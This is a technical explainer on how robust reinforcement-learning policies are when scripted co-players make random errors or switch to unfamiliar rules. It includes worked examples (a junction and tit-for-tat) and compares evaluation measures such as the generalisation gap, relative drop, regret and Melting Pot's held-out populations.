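# How Robust Reinforcement-Learning Policies Are When the Other Agents Change Their Behaviour

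## Learned policies, scripted co-players and two kinds of deviation

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions by making the actions that led to more reward more likely. This produces a policy, which is a rule, usually stored in the weights of a neural network, that gives each available action a probability based on the current situation. Many of the tasks for which people train policies involve other agents, such as driving a simulated car through traffic or having a robot take an object from somebody's hand. Training can need millions of steps of interaction, more than people could supply, so designers often use scripted co-players, which are programs that follow hand-written rules and do not learn. A policy can do very well with these co-players and still do badly once they begin to make mistakes or somebody replaces their rules with different ones.

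Suppose a learned car waits at a junction while a scripted car approaches on the main road. At each time step, the state s records the positions and speeds of both cars. The learner (the agent whose policy is under test) picks an action a, wait or pull out, with probability π(a | s). At the same time, the scripted car picks an action b, brake or carry on, with probability μ(b | s). The simulator then draws the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b) and gives the learner a reward. The learner gets a positive reward for getting across, a large penalty for a collision, and perhaps a small penalty for each second of waiting. Its return is the total reward over the episode, usually discounted by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1.

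Game theorists call this arrangement a stochastic game and reinforcement-learning researchers call it a Markov game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, the transition probabilities P, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. A Markov game with a single agent is a Markov decision process, or MDP, the problem that most reinforcement-learning algorithms address. Agents often see only part of the state. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, use the partially observable version, in which a policy selects actions based on the agent's own history of observations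 and actions.

### Folding the co-player into the environment

A co-player whose rule stays fixed can disappear from the description altogether. Suppose the learner is in state s and chooses a. The scripted car chooses b with probability μ(b | s), and the two actions together lead to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). The chance that the scripted car picks b and the next state is s′ is the product of the two. Adding up over everything the scripted car might do gives

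P_μ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

The co-player's action b no longer appears on the left. The same averaging turns the reward r(s, a, b) into r_μ(s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) r(s, a, b). With several independent co-players, the product of their probabilities replaces μ(b | s). The result is an ordinary single-agent MDP. Garrido-Merchán states as an exact result that the optimal policy of this MDP is a best response to the co-player, meaning a policy with the highest expected return against it.

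Suppose the scripted car at the junction always brakes when another car enters its lane. If it carried on instead, pulling out would end in a collision half the time. Then μ(brake | s) = 1 and μ(carry on | s) = 0, so in the folded environment, pulling out in front of traffic ends in a collision with probability 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.

When a script has a memory, the state has to include it. Tit-for-tat, the best-known script for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies the other player's last move. Garrido-Merchán folds it into the environment by defining the state as tit-for-tat's next move, which is whatever the learner has just played, so the problem has two states. With the usual payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator) and γ = 0.6, the best response defects when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and cooperates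 when it is about to defect. Its return is 7.8125 from the first state and 4.6875 from the second. If the learner cannot see the script's memory, as with a driver script that yields only after an internal timer runs out, the folded problem is still a single-agent one, but part of its state is hidden.

Scripts make convenient training partners because folding them into the environment leaves a single-agent problem, to which any single-agent algorithm can be applied. They are also cheaper than human partners. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots against models of human behaviour, some rule-based and some fitted to data, because training with real people is costly, slow and hard to scale.

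P_μ depends on the co-player's rule μ, so changing that rule changes the learner's environment, even if every road, engine and law of motion stays the same. Leibo and colleagues' test suite keeps the physical part of each game, which they call the substrate, and substitutes an unfamiliar background population of co-players, because a policy that is effective against a fixed set of co-players may become useless when they change. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), most existing benchmarks test driving policies against a single rule-based traffic model, and researchers often train the policies against that same model. A policy can then overfit to the model's regularities and keep its high score, because the test contains the same regularities.

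### Action noise and rule shift

The co-player can depart from its training behaviour in two ways that call for separate treatment. Under action noise it keeps its rule but sometimes slips. At each step, with probability ε, a random action replaces the one the rule selected:

μ_ε(b | s) = (1 − ε) μ(b | s) + ε u(b),

where u gives every action the same probability. Putting μ_ε into the folding formula gives P_με = (1 − ε) P_μ + ε P_u, so the noisy environment is a weighted mixture of the training environment and one in which the co-player acts entirely at random. At the junction, ε = 0.2 makes the scripted car carry on one time in ten, since half of the random actions are "brake" anyway, and the collision probability for pulling out rises from 0 to 0.05.

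That halving matters when comparing studies, because some flip actions instead of randomising them. In the noisy tournament in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), each action has a 5% chance of being flipped. With two actions, this is equivalent to ε = 0.10 in the formula above. More generally, if a deterministic script has k actions, random replacement changes its action with probability ε(1 − 1/k), so the same ε is a somewhat stronger disturbance in a game with more actions. Even a low rate can have a large effect. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) cites a result from the early tournaments that when two tit-for-tat players meet, one slip ends their mutual cooperation and leaves them taking turns to defect until another slip occurs.

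A rule shift replaces μ with a different rule ν that the learner never met in training, and P_ν takes the place of P_μ. Traffic simulation supplies good examples:

- The Intelligent Driver Model, the standard script, sets a car's acceleration to A[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g₀/g)²]. Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, g the gap to the car in front, g₀ the gap that safety requires, and A and δ are constants. The car speeds up on an open road and brakes as the gap closes.
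- A constant-speed car keeps going whatever happens around it. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses such cars, alongside Intelligent Driver cars, to stand in for distracted or uncooperative drivers in tests of a learned merging policy.
- A log-replay car retraces a trajectory recorded from a real vehicle. Its path may look entirely human, but it cannot react to the learner. Distelzweig and colleagues include it in their suite of traffic agents.

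If the scripted car at the junction switches from the first rule to the second, pulling out ends in a collision with probability 0.5, ten times the probability under noise of ε = 0.2. The shift can also be much milder. Jiang and colleagues fit one set of driver models to 40 recordings of German motorway traffic for training and a separate set to another 20 recordings for evaluation, so even a driver model of the same type has re-estimated parameters in evaluation. The new co-player can also be a trained network. Distelzweig and colleagues obtain aggressive, normal and cautious traffic from a single network by changing the reward weights it receives as input. The folding formula still applies as long as the network and those weights stay fixed.

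Several other disturbances also lower a policy's score and can be confused with these deviations. Sensor noise alters what the learner observes, and control noise adds random errors to the learner's commands, but neither changes the co-player's rule. Their effects can differ greatly, even on one robot. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) includes results from an earlier benchmark in which the return of a policy for a simulated running robot fell from 5751 to 901 under observation noise and to 3790 under action noise of the same standard deviation. Equal standard deviations are not necessarily equally severe disturbances. The task also has no co-player, so these figures are not evidence about co-player noise.

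A change in physics is harder to distinguish from a change in another agent's behaviour. A wet road changes P and a new driver changes μ, but the learner experiences only their combination, P_μ. Wibowo and colleagues accordingly count a change in the rule by which obstacles move as a change in transition dynamics. This is correct for a learner that treats everything outside itself as environment. The distinction matters for agents that model the road separately from the other driver, because a change in the driver's rule then makes only the driver model wrong.

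Finally, co-players may keep learning, in which case μ, and therefore P_μ, changes from episode to episode. The learner no longer has a fixed MDP to solve, and Garrido-Merchán points out that the usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning, a classic single-agent algorithm, no longer holds. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general survey of the field, likewise notes that, from a single agent's perspective, the transition probabilities become non-stationary even though the underlying game does not change. Action noise and rule shift are simpler because the co-player's rule changes only once, between training and testing.

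### Agents with and without a model

Agents differ in where they store whatever they learned about the co-player in training. A model-free agent learns a policy or a table of action values directly and does not predict future states when it acts. The standard example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps and records the results. For each action, it estimates an advantage, the amount by which the outcome exceeded the prediction of a second network, the value network. It then adjusts the policy over several passes through the recorded data, making actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, before collecting new data.

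The danger lies in adjusting too far on the strength of one batch. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let Â be the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)Â),

where the clip function holds ρ within the stated limits and c is typically 0.2. Once an action has become 20% more likely, there is nothing to gain from pushing it further on the same data. On seven simulated robot tasks, with three training runs on each and scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any restraint.

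When PPO trains against a script, each recorded transition is a sample from P_μ, and no part of the algorithm represents μ separately. At test time the policy network's weights are frozen and the value network is not used. If the policy network is recurrent, it carries a memory from step to step that still changes during an episode. A frozen recurrent policy can therefore respond to what a co-player has done so far, but only in ways fixed during training.

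A model-based agent can use a model of how its environment evolves to help train its policy (background planning) or to choose each action as it acts (decision-time planning). *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which uses background planning. Its world model learns to predict what comes next and the reward. An encoder compresses each observation into a short code, and a recurrent network keeps a summary of the past, from which it predicts the next code. Starting from real recorded moments, the world model and the policy network (the actor) generate sequences of 16 predicted steps. A critic network estimates the return from each predicted state, including rewards beyond the sixteenth step, and the actor learns only from these predicted sequences. The world model, actor and critic train together while the agent gathers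 new experience in the real environment.

DreamerV3 acts by sampling from the actor without lookahead, much as PPO does. Part of the world model must still run, because the actor's input is the encoder's code together with the recurrent summary. At test time, all the weights are frozen, the recurrent summary changes with every observation, and the parts of the model that predict rewards and generate sequences are unused.

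Tree search belongs to the second group. In *POSGGym*, a library of small multi-agent environments, Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues describe the common form, Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the agent simulates many possible futures from the current situation. Each simulation descends through the tree of action sequences explored so far, favouring actions that have done well while still trying neglected ones. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new node and estimates that node's value, either by simulating further play or by using a stored value function. It then passes the estimate back up the branch, updating the values and visit counts there. When time runs out (between 0.1 and 20 seconds a move in these experiments), the agent takes the action at the root with, for instance, the highest value or the most visits.

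To simulate a step, the search needs a value for b, so it must have a co-player model μ̂ as well as the transition model P, and it plans in P_μ̂. The simplest planner that Schwartz and colleagues test assumes that the co-player acts uniformly at random. Others use five or six candidate policies and a belief, which is a probability for each candidate, and update the belief from what they observe. If the other car barely slows on entering an intersection, the probability of the "aggressive" candidate rises and that of the "cautious" one falls, and the search can respond by keeping a greater distance. At test time, the belief and the search tree change at every step, while the transition model, the candidate policies and any learned networks that guide the search stay fixed. The planner can therefore only redistribute probability among its existing candidates, and it will simulate a driver who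 resembles none of them as one of them.

Schwartz and colleagues call a test in-distribution when the co-players come from the population used for planning or training, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. The generalisation gap is the difference in average return between the two. Schwartz and colleagues also build a hybrid in which a PPO policy, trained as a best response to the known population, guides the tree search, so the families are not sharply separated. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a definition of decision-time planning that does not require an explicit world model. By that definition, the families could also overlap because a network designed to be model-free may have learned some form of planning in training.

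## Why the return falls when a co-player changes

The generalisation gap is a single number that can have several causes. The new co-player may have made the task harder, so that no policy could score as well as before. The learner may still be playing a best response to the co-player's old behaviour. Or the new behaviour may take the learner into states it rarely saw in training, so training did little to correct its network's outputs there.

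Suppose that at the junction the learner receives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision, and 0.8 for waiting until the road clears, whatever the other car does. It trains with the script that always brakes, so it learns to pull out and receives 1. If a constant-speed car then replaces the script and half of the learner's attempts end in a collision, its average return falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, a gap of 5.5. Only 0.2 of this gap was unavoidable, because a learner that knew how the new car behaved would wait and receive 0.8. The remaining 5.3 arises because the learner still pulls out, though the other car no longer brakes.

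Under action noise, the noise rate ε determines how much of the fall comes from the harder task and how much from the learner's failure to adapt. Pulling out immediately leads to a collision with probability ε/4, so it earns 1 − 11ε/4 on average. At ε = 0.02 that is 0.945, which is still better than waiting, so the whole fall of 0.055 comes from the harder task. At ε = 0.2 it is 0.45, and waiting would be better. The learner's failure to wait accounts for 0.35 of the total fall of 0.55. The best response switches from pulling out to waiting at ε ≈ 0.07.

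The same accounting works for any task. Let J(π, μ) be the expected return of policy π with co-player μ, and J*(μ) the return of a best response to μ. Suppose training succeeded, so that the learned policy π achieves J*(μ). Let π̄ be an ideal version of π that acts optimally against μ in every state, including the states that training never reached. When ν replaces μ,

J(π, μ) − J(π, ν) = [J*(μ) − J*(ν)] + [J*(ν) − J(π̄, ν)] + [J(π̄, ν) − J(π, ν)].

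The bracketed terms are, from left to right, the losses from a harder task, an outdated best response and uncorrected outputs. The second term cannot be negative, because no policy scores above J*(ν). The other two can be negative, because the changed co-player may make the task easier, and an output that training never corrected may happen to work well with that co-player. Finding J*(ν) usually means training a new policy with the changed co-player.

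Rock-paper-scissors shows how an outdated best response alone can lower the return. Against an opponent that always plays rock, a learner soon settles on paper and wins every game. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) points out that if the opponent switches to scissors, the same policy never wins. Scissors is no harder to beat than rock, and the game has no unfamiliar states, so the entire fall comes from responding to a move the opponent no longer makes.

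### States where nothing corrected the network

Uncorrected outputs depend on how neural networks learn. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates them in a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then must walk to the far end and enter the goal of the same colour. The correct goal gives a reward of +1 and the wrong one gives −1. The agent has memory, and at first it needs to remember the signal. Once it has settled on an upper route for green and a lower route for purple, its position alone is enough to identify the correct goal, and the network can stop using the signal.

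Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze with PPO and tested them in a version with a patch of ice in the middle that slides agents from one route to the other. Agents that had slid across could no longer choose the correct goal. The PPO agents' return on the ice, averaged over 10 seeds, rose early in training and then fell as they committed to their routes. The maze was still solvable with the ice, since agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns action values from a store of past experience, kept scoring optimally when the store held 100,000 steps. When it held only the last 10,000, it filled with near-identical journeys, and the DQN agents also got worse on the ice.

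Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. The agent's own policy creates a correlation, here between position and signal, that the maze does not contain. An agent that walks to the green goal by its usual route always receives +1 there, but if something else puts it there, the reward is +1 or −1 depending on the signal. Confounding is present when those two predictions differ. The maze has no co-player, and Suau and colleagues built their environments to show the effect, so how often it occurs in realistic tasks remains open. But a co-player that blocks the usual route would push the learner off it, as the ice does.

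Some states never come up in training. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) studies programs that learn by copying an expert. Its main lower bound relies on such states, where the program has no information about what the expert would do and has to act more or less arbitrarily. Training also does little to correct errors in rare states, because the loss is an average over recorded experience. If a state makes up one in 10,000 samples, even a gross error there barely changes the loss. Learned models of the environment have the same weakness. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) constructs an example in which a model assigns a reward of 20 to a rarely visited region where the true rewards are negative, so the best policy according to the model goes straight to that region.

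### The worst case under action noise

How much could a given rate of errors cost? Imagine running an episode twice with the same random numbers, once with the original script and once with action noise. The two runs are identical until noise first replaces an action. Each of the script's T actions escapes replacement with probability 1 − ε, so all of them escape with probability (1 − ε)^T, and in that case the two returns are equal. In every other case they can differ by at most the range of possible returns, G_max − G_min. The expected loss is therefore at most

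[1 − (1 − ε)^T] × (G_max − G_min).

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove an inequality of the same form for imitation learning, where the loss is at most the range of returns multiplied by the probability that the copy and the expert differ in at least one action of the episode. The learner makes the errors in that case, but the argument holds whoever makes them. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) instead relates small changes in behaviour at each step to the change in value over a whole Markov game by working backwards from the last step, adding the immediate effect of each change to the effect carried back from later ones.

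With ε = 0.05 and T = 50, noise replaces only 2.5 actions per episode on average, but the bound permits a loss of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, of the range. If the script is deterministic and has two actions, half of the replacements change nothing, and the bound drops to 72%. Each additional noisy co-player raises the bound, because it adds another T chances of an error.

The return does fall this much in some tasks. Suppose a learner and a scripted robot carry a pane of glass for 50 steps, with a reward only on arrival, and any replaced action makes the scripted robot let go. Their success rate falls from 1 to 0.08. If the scripted robot were working in another room, the same noise would not reduce the learner's return. The bound is the same in both cases, so only an experiment can show how far the return actually falls.

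The two cases differ in whether the pair can recover from an error. Let κ be the largest loss that one wrong action by the co-player can cause, provided the co-player goes back to its script afterwards. Noise replaces εT actions on average, so the expected loss is at most εTκ. If κ is 1% of the range, the expected loss over 50 steps at ε = 0.05 is at most 2.5% of the range. Foster and colleagues call the corresponding quantity for an imitator's errors the recoverability parameter. Here κ depends on the learner as well as the task, because the learner's reaction can turn a small error by the co-player into a large loss.

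Neither bound applies to a rule shift, because no small ε limits how much the co-player's behaviour changes. The new rule may differ from the old one at every step, in which case the return could fall by as much as its full range.

### A worked example: tit-for-tat

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is simple enough to work out all of this exactly. In this example, the training co-player is a tit-for-tat script and the payoffs are the same as before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects). The alternating best response from the earlier example suits only an impatient learner. Once γ exceeds 2/3, a steady 3 is worth more than alternating between 5 and 0, so the learner should cooperate every round. We assume the learner is very patient, so that only its average payoff over a long match matters.

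Suppose one training run produces a learner that always cooperates, and another produces one that itself plays tit-for-tat, starting with cooperation. When paired with the script, each learner cooperates in every round and earns 3 per round, the best possible result.

Suppose noise flips the script's move with probability 0.01, which is equivalent to ε = 0.02. Against the learner that always cooperates, the script selects cooperation in every round, and noise leaves that move unchanged 99% of the time. The learner therefore averages 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97.

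The tit-for-tat learner reacts to each flip, so its payoff depends on the moves that follow. Two letters describe each round, the learner's move first and then the script's, with C for cooperation and D for defection. In the next round, the learner copies the script's move, and the script copies the learner's unless noise flips the script's move.

| This round | Next round, no flip (0.99) | Next round, flip (0.01) |
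|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | CD |
| CD | DC | DD |
| DC | CD | CC |
| DD | DD | DC |

Each of the four outcomes appears once in the middle column and once in the right-hand column. If all four are equally likely in one round, each has probability 0.99 × 1/4 + 0.01 × 1/4 = 1/4 in the next, so the uniform distribution is stationary. It is the only stationary distribution because the chain can move from any outcome to any other. The learner's long-run average is therefore (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

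The flip probability cancels out of the long-run average, so rarer errors only postpone the damage. Over 200 rounds that start from mutual cooperation, the tit-for-tat learner averages about 2.61 if the script errs 1% of the time and 2.95 if it errs 0.1% of the time, but both averages fall to 2.25 in a long enough match. In terms of the previous bound, the constant cooperator loses 3 points once for each flip, while the tit-for-tat learner keeps losing half a point per round for as long as the two take turns defecting.

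Game theorists have known about this weakness for decades. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, credit Molander with showing in 1985 that tit-for-tat collapses under arbitrarily small error rates. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, note that two tit-for-tat players who make mistakes earn no more in the long run than two players who choose at random. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use somewhat different payoffs and also find that when both players make errors, all four combinations of cooperation and defection are equally likely. Among the 16 deterministic rules that look back one round, they find that always cooperating is the best reply to a tit-for-tat player who makes mistakes.

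A rule shift reverses the ranking. If the script becomes "always defect", the constant cooperator earns 0 in every round, while the tit-for-tat learner earns 0 once and then 1 in every later round. The table also has rows for the highest average that any policy could reach with each co-player and for tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row.

| Learner | Tit-for-tat (training) | Tit-for-tat, 1% of moves flipped | Always defect |
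|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2.97 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.25 | about 1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 3 | about 2.97 | about 1 |
| Best possible | 3 | 2.97 | 1 |

This example shows all the causes of loss. The flips make the task harder, but they lower the best possible return by only 0.03, and the constant cooperator loses no more than that. The tit-for-tat learner loses another 0.72 because it answers a defection with a defection. That response is a mistake even against the original script, which would have returned to cooperation by itself, but training never corrected it because the script never defected first. The shift to "always defect" lowers the best possible return by 2, since nobody can earn more than 1 from such an opponent. The constant cooperator loses another 1 because it keeps playing a best response to tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat learner avoids that loss only because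 answering defection with defection happens to be right against this opponent.

The gap alone would be misleading. The tit-for-tat learner has a smaller gap under noise (0.75), where it played badly, than under the rule shift (2), where it could hardly have done better.

The ranking reverses because a single defection is ambiguous. It may be a slip, which the learner should ignore, or the first sign of a new rule, which it should respond to. Mahadew and Shock calculate that a slip is the more likely explanation only when the learner's prior probability that the other player meant to cooperate is greater than 1 minus the flip probability. With a 1% flip probability, that means more than 99%. Tit-for-two-tats avoids the problem by waiting for a second defection, and it matches the best possible average in every column of the table. But a policy's robustness depends on which changes it faces.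 Against a script that alternates between defection and cooperation, tit-for-two-tats never sees two defections in a row, so it keeps cooperating and averages 1.5, while tit-for-tat averages 2.5.

### What training with one script leaves undecided

These learners could not have been distinguished by their training scores. Once they have settled into playing with the tit-for-tat script, they all produce the same record of mutual cooperation in every round. Training compares the returns of recorded actions, so more of these identical records cannot favour one policy over another. Early in training, while the learner is still trying defection, the data contain some information about what follows it. Those rounds become rare as the learner commits to cooperation, and Suau and colleagues suggest that a network may then forget what it learned from them.

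Kim and colleagues describe what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players hold beliefs about what the others would do in circumstances that never arise. These beliefs may be wrong, but nothing the players observe contradicts them, and given those beliefs, no player expects to gain by acting differently. A policy trained with one scripted co-player is in much the same position, because training never tests its responses to anything the script doesn't do.

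That response is largely an accident of the network's initial weights, the order of the samples, and the way the network extends what it learned in familiar states to unfamiliar ones. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such accidents can matter when two agents learn together. They repeated the same training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired agents from different runs. In a game of laser tag on a small map, the pair's combined return fell from 30.44 with the original partner to 20.03 with one from another run, a loss of 34%. On the map with the largest effect, it fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 72%. When the agents only gathered apples, the loss was 0.3%, presumably because they had no need to coordinate.

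Those partners were also learners, so changing the seed changed both the agent and its partner. A scripted partner stays the same from run to run, so only the learner can vary. Lanctot and colleagues' figures therefore show how strongly policies can come to depend on a particular partner, but they do not measure how much policies trained with the same scripted partner vary.

The return can fall even when a policy was trained against varied opponents. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* trained strategies against a large collection of opponents. In the tournament without noise, a lookup table based on both players' recent moves and the opponent's first two came first with 2.955 points per turn, and a small neural network scored 2.912. In the noisy tournament, where each move had a 5% chance of being flipped, the network came fourth with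 2.410 and the lookup table dropped out of the top 15. The paper attributes this to the last two rounds being less informative once accidental defections are mixed with probes, apologies and retaliation.

Training with one script leaves some choices open, but it also rewards others that suit only that script. At the junction, a cautious learner that always waits earns 0.8 per episode, while one that relies on the script to brake earns 1, so training removes the caution. If a script reacts too generously, or never reacts at all, as in log replay, the learner comes to rely on that behaviour.

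Subtler habits come from regularities that the learner and its scripted co-player create together. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, gives an example with a single agent, which has to fetch a key from one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other end. The agent can observe its position and whether it holds the key. During training it always starts near the key, so whenever it is close to the door it already has the key, and its position is enough to choose the right action. If the same agent starts near the door without the key, a policy based on position alone will head for the door, even though the agent can observe that it doesn't have the key.

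The way training uses data strengthens such habits. Suau points out that, for a given position, a batch of recent experience often contains only cases in which the agent has the key. An update based on raw action values can then assign a high value to "near the door, go right" with no counterexample to correct it. Using advantages instead gives common cases less weight and rare ones more, and agents trained this way in three small environments coped better with unfamiliar trajectories. The protection is incomplete, since PPO also uses advantages and its agents still failed on the ice.

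If a scripted driver brakes at the same point every time, the learner can take a similar shortcut. It can time its move by its own position and the seconds elapsed, without using the other car's speed. The shortcut fails when the other driver brakes late.

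## How the fall is measured over repeated seeded runs

A learner that responds to the other car and one that acts only on elapsed time can get the same training score, so only a test with a changed co-player will separate them. The test should change only the co-player. The policy should therefore be frozen, because a learner that kept training would start adapting to the new co-player, and its score would mix robustness with speed of learning. Many implementations also rescale observations by a running mean and variance, which must stop updating along with the network's weights. A recurrent memory or a planner's belief should be reset at the start of each episode.

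Experimenters should also decide in advance which training checkpoint to use as the frozen policy. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, re-examined results on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. Some papers had reported the highest score reached at any point in training instead of the final one. When an older algorithm was scored the same way, it scored far above a newer algorithm that had appeared to beat it. The final checkpoint alone can also mislead. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the standard deviation of a typical DQN run's return over its last 20 checkpoints was 5.1 to 21.0 points, depending on the variant and the task, compared with at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. For a learner that fluctuates this much, an average over several late checkpoints,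 chosen beforehand, is a fairer score.

### Noise levels, held-out families and crossed tests

To measure the effect of action noise, experimenters test the same frozen policies at several values of ε, such as 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The return at ε = 0, with the unaltered script, is the baseline. Several intermediate values are needed because the return may not fall linearly with ε, and which of two agents scores higher may depend on ε.

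A rule shift has no such adjustable size, but we can create one by varying a parameter inside the rule, such as the gap that a scripted driver keeps. This is more informative than letting the new rule ν replace the old rule μ in a fraction λ of episodes. For a frozen policy π, the average return under that mixture is (1 − λ)J(π, μ) + λJ(π, ν), a straight line between two values that the test has already measured.

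The new rules should come from families not used in training. If a designer writes 100 Intelligent Driver cars with slightly different target speeds, trains on 80 and tests on the other 20, nearly every test car closely resembles a training car, so the test measures interpolation. Holding out a whole family, such as all the cars that never brake, tests the learner on a kind of reaction it has not seen. Tuning needs another separate family, because choosing a learning rate by its score on the final test family is in effect training on that family.

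Even then, a single pair of training set and test set cannot tell an unfamiliar co-player from a difficult one. Suppose P and Q are two families of scripted drivers. Experimenters train one group of learners with each family, test both groups with both families, and find these average returns:

| | Tested with P | Tested with Q |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with P | 80 | 50 |
| Trained with Q | 60 | 55 |

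The learners trained with P lose 30 points when they move to Q, but even the learners trained with Q score only 55 there. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for 5 points of the loss, and the difficulty of Q accounts for the other 25. The Q-trained learners gain 5 points when they move to P, whose co-players they have never met, although they still score 20 points below the P-trained learners there. Averaging the two gaps gives (30 − 5)/2 = 12.5 points, and the difference in difficulty cancels out. The calculation needs all four cells, which is the reason to cross every training set with every test set, as Schwartz and colleagues do with their populations.

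### Gap, relative drop, degradation curve and regret

Researchers measure the fall in several ways. The generalisation gap, G = J(π, μ) − J(π, ν), is the loss in the same units as the return. The relative drop, G / J(π, μ), is that loss as a fraction of the original return. A degradation curve plots J(π, μ_ε) against the noise rate ε. Regret, J*(ν) − J(π, ν), is how far the policy's return falls below that of a best response to the changed co-player.

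In an invented example, agent A earns 100 with the training script and agent B earns 40. New policies trained with the noisy script earn 90 at ε = 0.2 and 70 at ε = 0.4, and serve as the best responses.

| | A at ε = 0.2 | B at ε = 0.2 | A at ε = 0.4 | B at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 70 | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| Generalisation gap | 30 | 16 | 90 | 20 |
| Relative drop | 30% | 40% | 90% | 50% |
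| Regret | 20 | 66 | 60 | 50 |

At ε = 0.2, B has the smaller gap, partly because its return was low to begin with, while A has the smaller relative drop, the smaller regret and nearly three times the return. At ε = 0.4, B is ahead on every measure. Averaging the return over ε = 0, 0.2 and 0.4 gives 60 for A and 28 for B, which doesn't show that B overtakes A between ε = 0.2 and 0.4. The average would also shift if more values of ε were tested at one end of the range. The whole curve is therefore worth printing.

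Another weakness of the relative drop is that it changes when a constant is added to every return. If every episode's return rises by 100 and the agents behave as before, the relative drop at ε = 0.2 becomes 15% for A (from 200 to 170) and 11.4% for B (from 140 to 124), which reverses their ranking. The ratio also becomes very large when the baseline is near zero and has the wrong sign when the baseline is negative. Wibowo and colleagues avoid these problems in their own measures by rescaling every score between fixed lower and upper bounds for the task. On a scale from −1000 to 0, for example, a return of −100 becomes 0.9.

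In the same paper's tests of vision-based driving policies in changed weather, percentage loss and final return ranked two methods, DrQ and SRM, differently. In the hardest weather, DrQ lost about 40% of its training return, falling from 38 to 23, while SRM lost about 51% but still scored higher, falling from 92 to 45. The same arithmetic applies when other agents change their behaviour instead of the weather, so a small percentage loss from a low starting return is weak evidence of robustness.

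With a single changed co-player, regret ranks agents in the same order as their returns, because it subtracts each return from the same number. Regret is more useful for comparing different changes in co-player behaviour. At ε = 0.4, A has a gap of 90, but 30 of that was unavoidable, since even a retrained policy gets only 70. However, J*(ν) comes from training, which can fall short of the best possible return. If retraining with the new co-player gets PPO to 65 and a model-based agent to 90, then a model-free learner with a return of 55 has a regret of 10 against PPO and 35 against the model-based agent. Comparisons between agent types should use one common reference, preferably the best policy anybody has trained, and score it on fresh episodes, because a policy chosen for its high score was probably lucky in the episodes used to choose it.

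### Melting Pot's held-out populations

Leibo and colleagues created Melting Pot, a standard test that holds out co-players from training. Each test scenario pairs a substrate with an unfamiliar background population. Researchers may train in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. Essentially the only limit in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) is that they may not train on the test scenarios. The agents stop learning before they enter a scenario. Leibo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to help make the background players, so they didn't have to write every test opponent by hand and could offer more than 80 scenarios. The second version has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios.

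In a scenario with N places, the learners under test, or focal players, fill m and the background players fill the rest. The score is the focal per-capita return,

R̄ = (1/m) Σ E[R_i], summed over the m focal players,

where R_i is the total reward of player i. The background players' own rewards do not count. With their fixed policies folded into the environment, what remains is a smaller game among the focal players.

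In resident mode the focal players are the majority, and the test is whether their way of cooperating still works when a few strangers join. Most of a learner's partners still come from its own population, so even a serious weakness against strangers may barely lower the score. In visitor mode the focal players are the minority, and a common purpose is to test whether a newcomer can pick up and follow the local conventions without retraining. A scenario with a single visitor is the closest match to a lone learner whose co-players have changed. Leibo and colleagues found that training for the group's total reward often produced policies less robust to unfamiliar players than training for individual reward.

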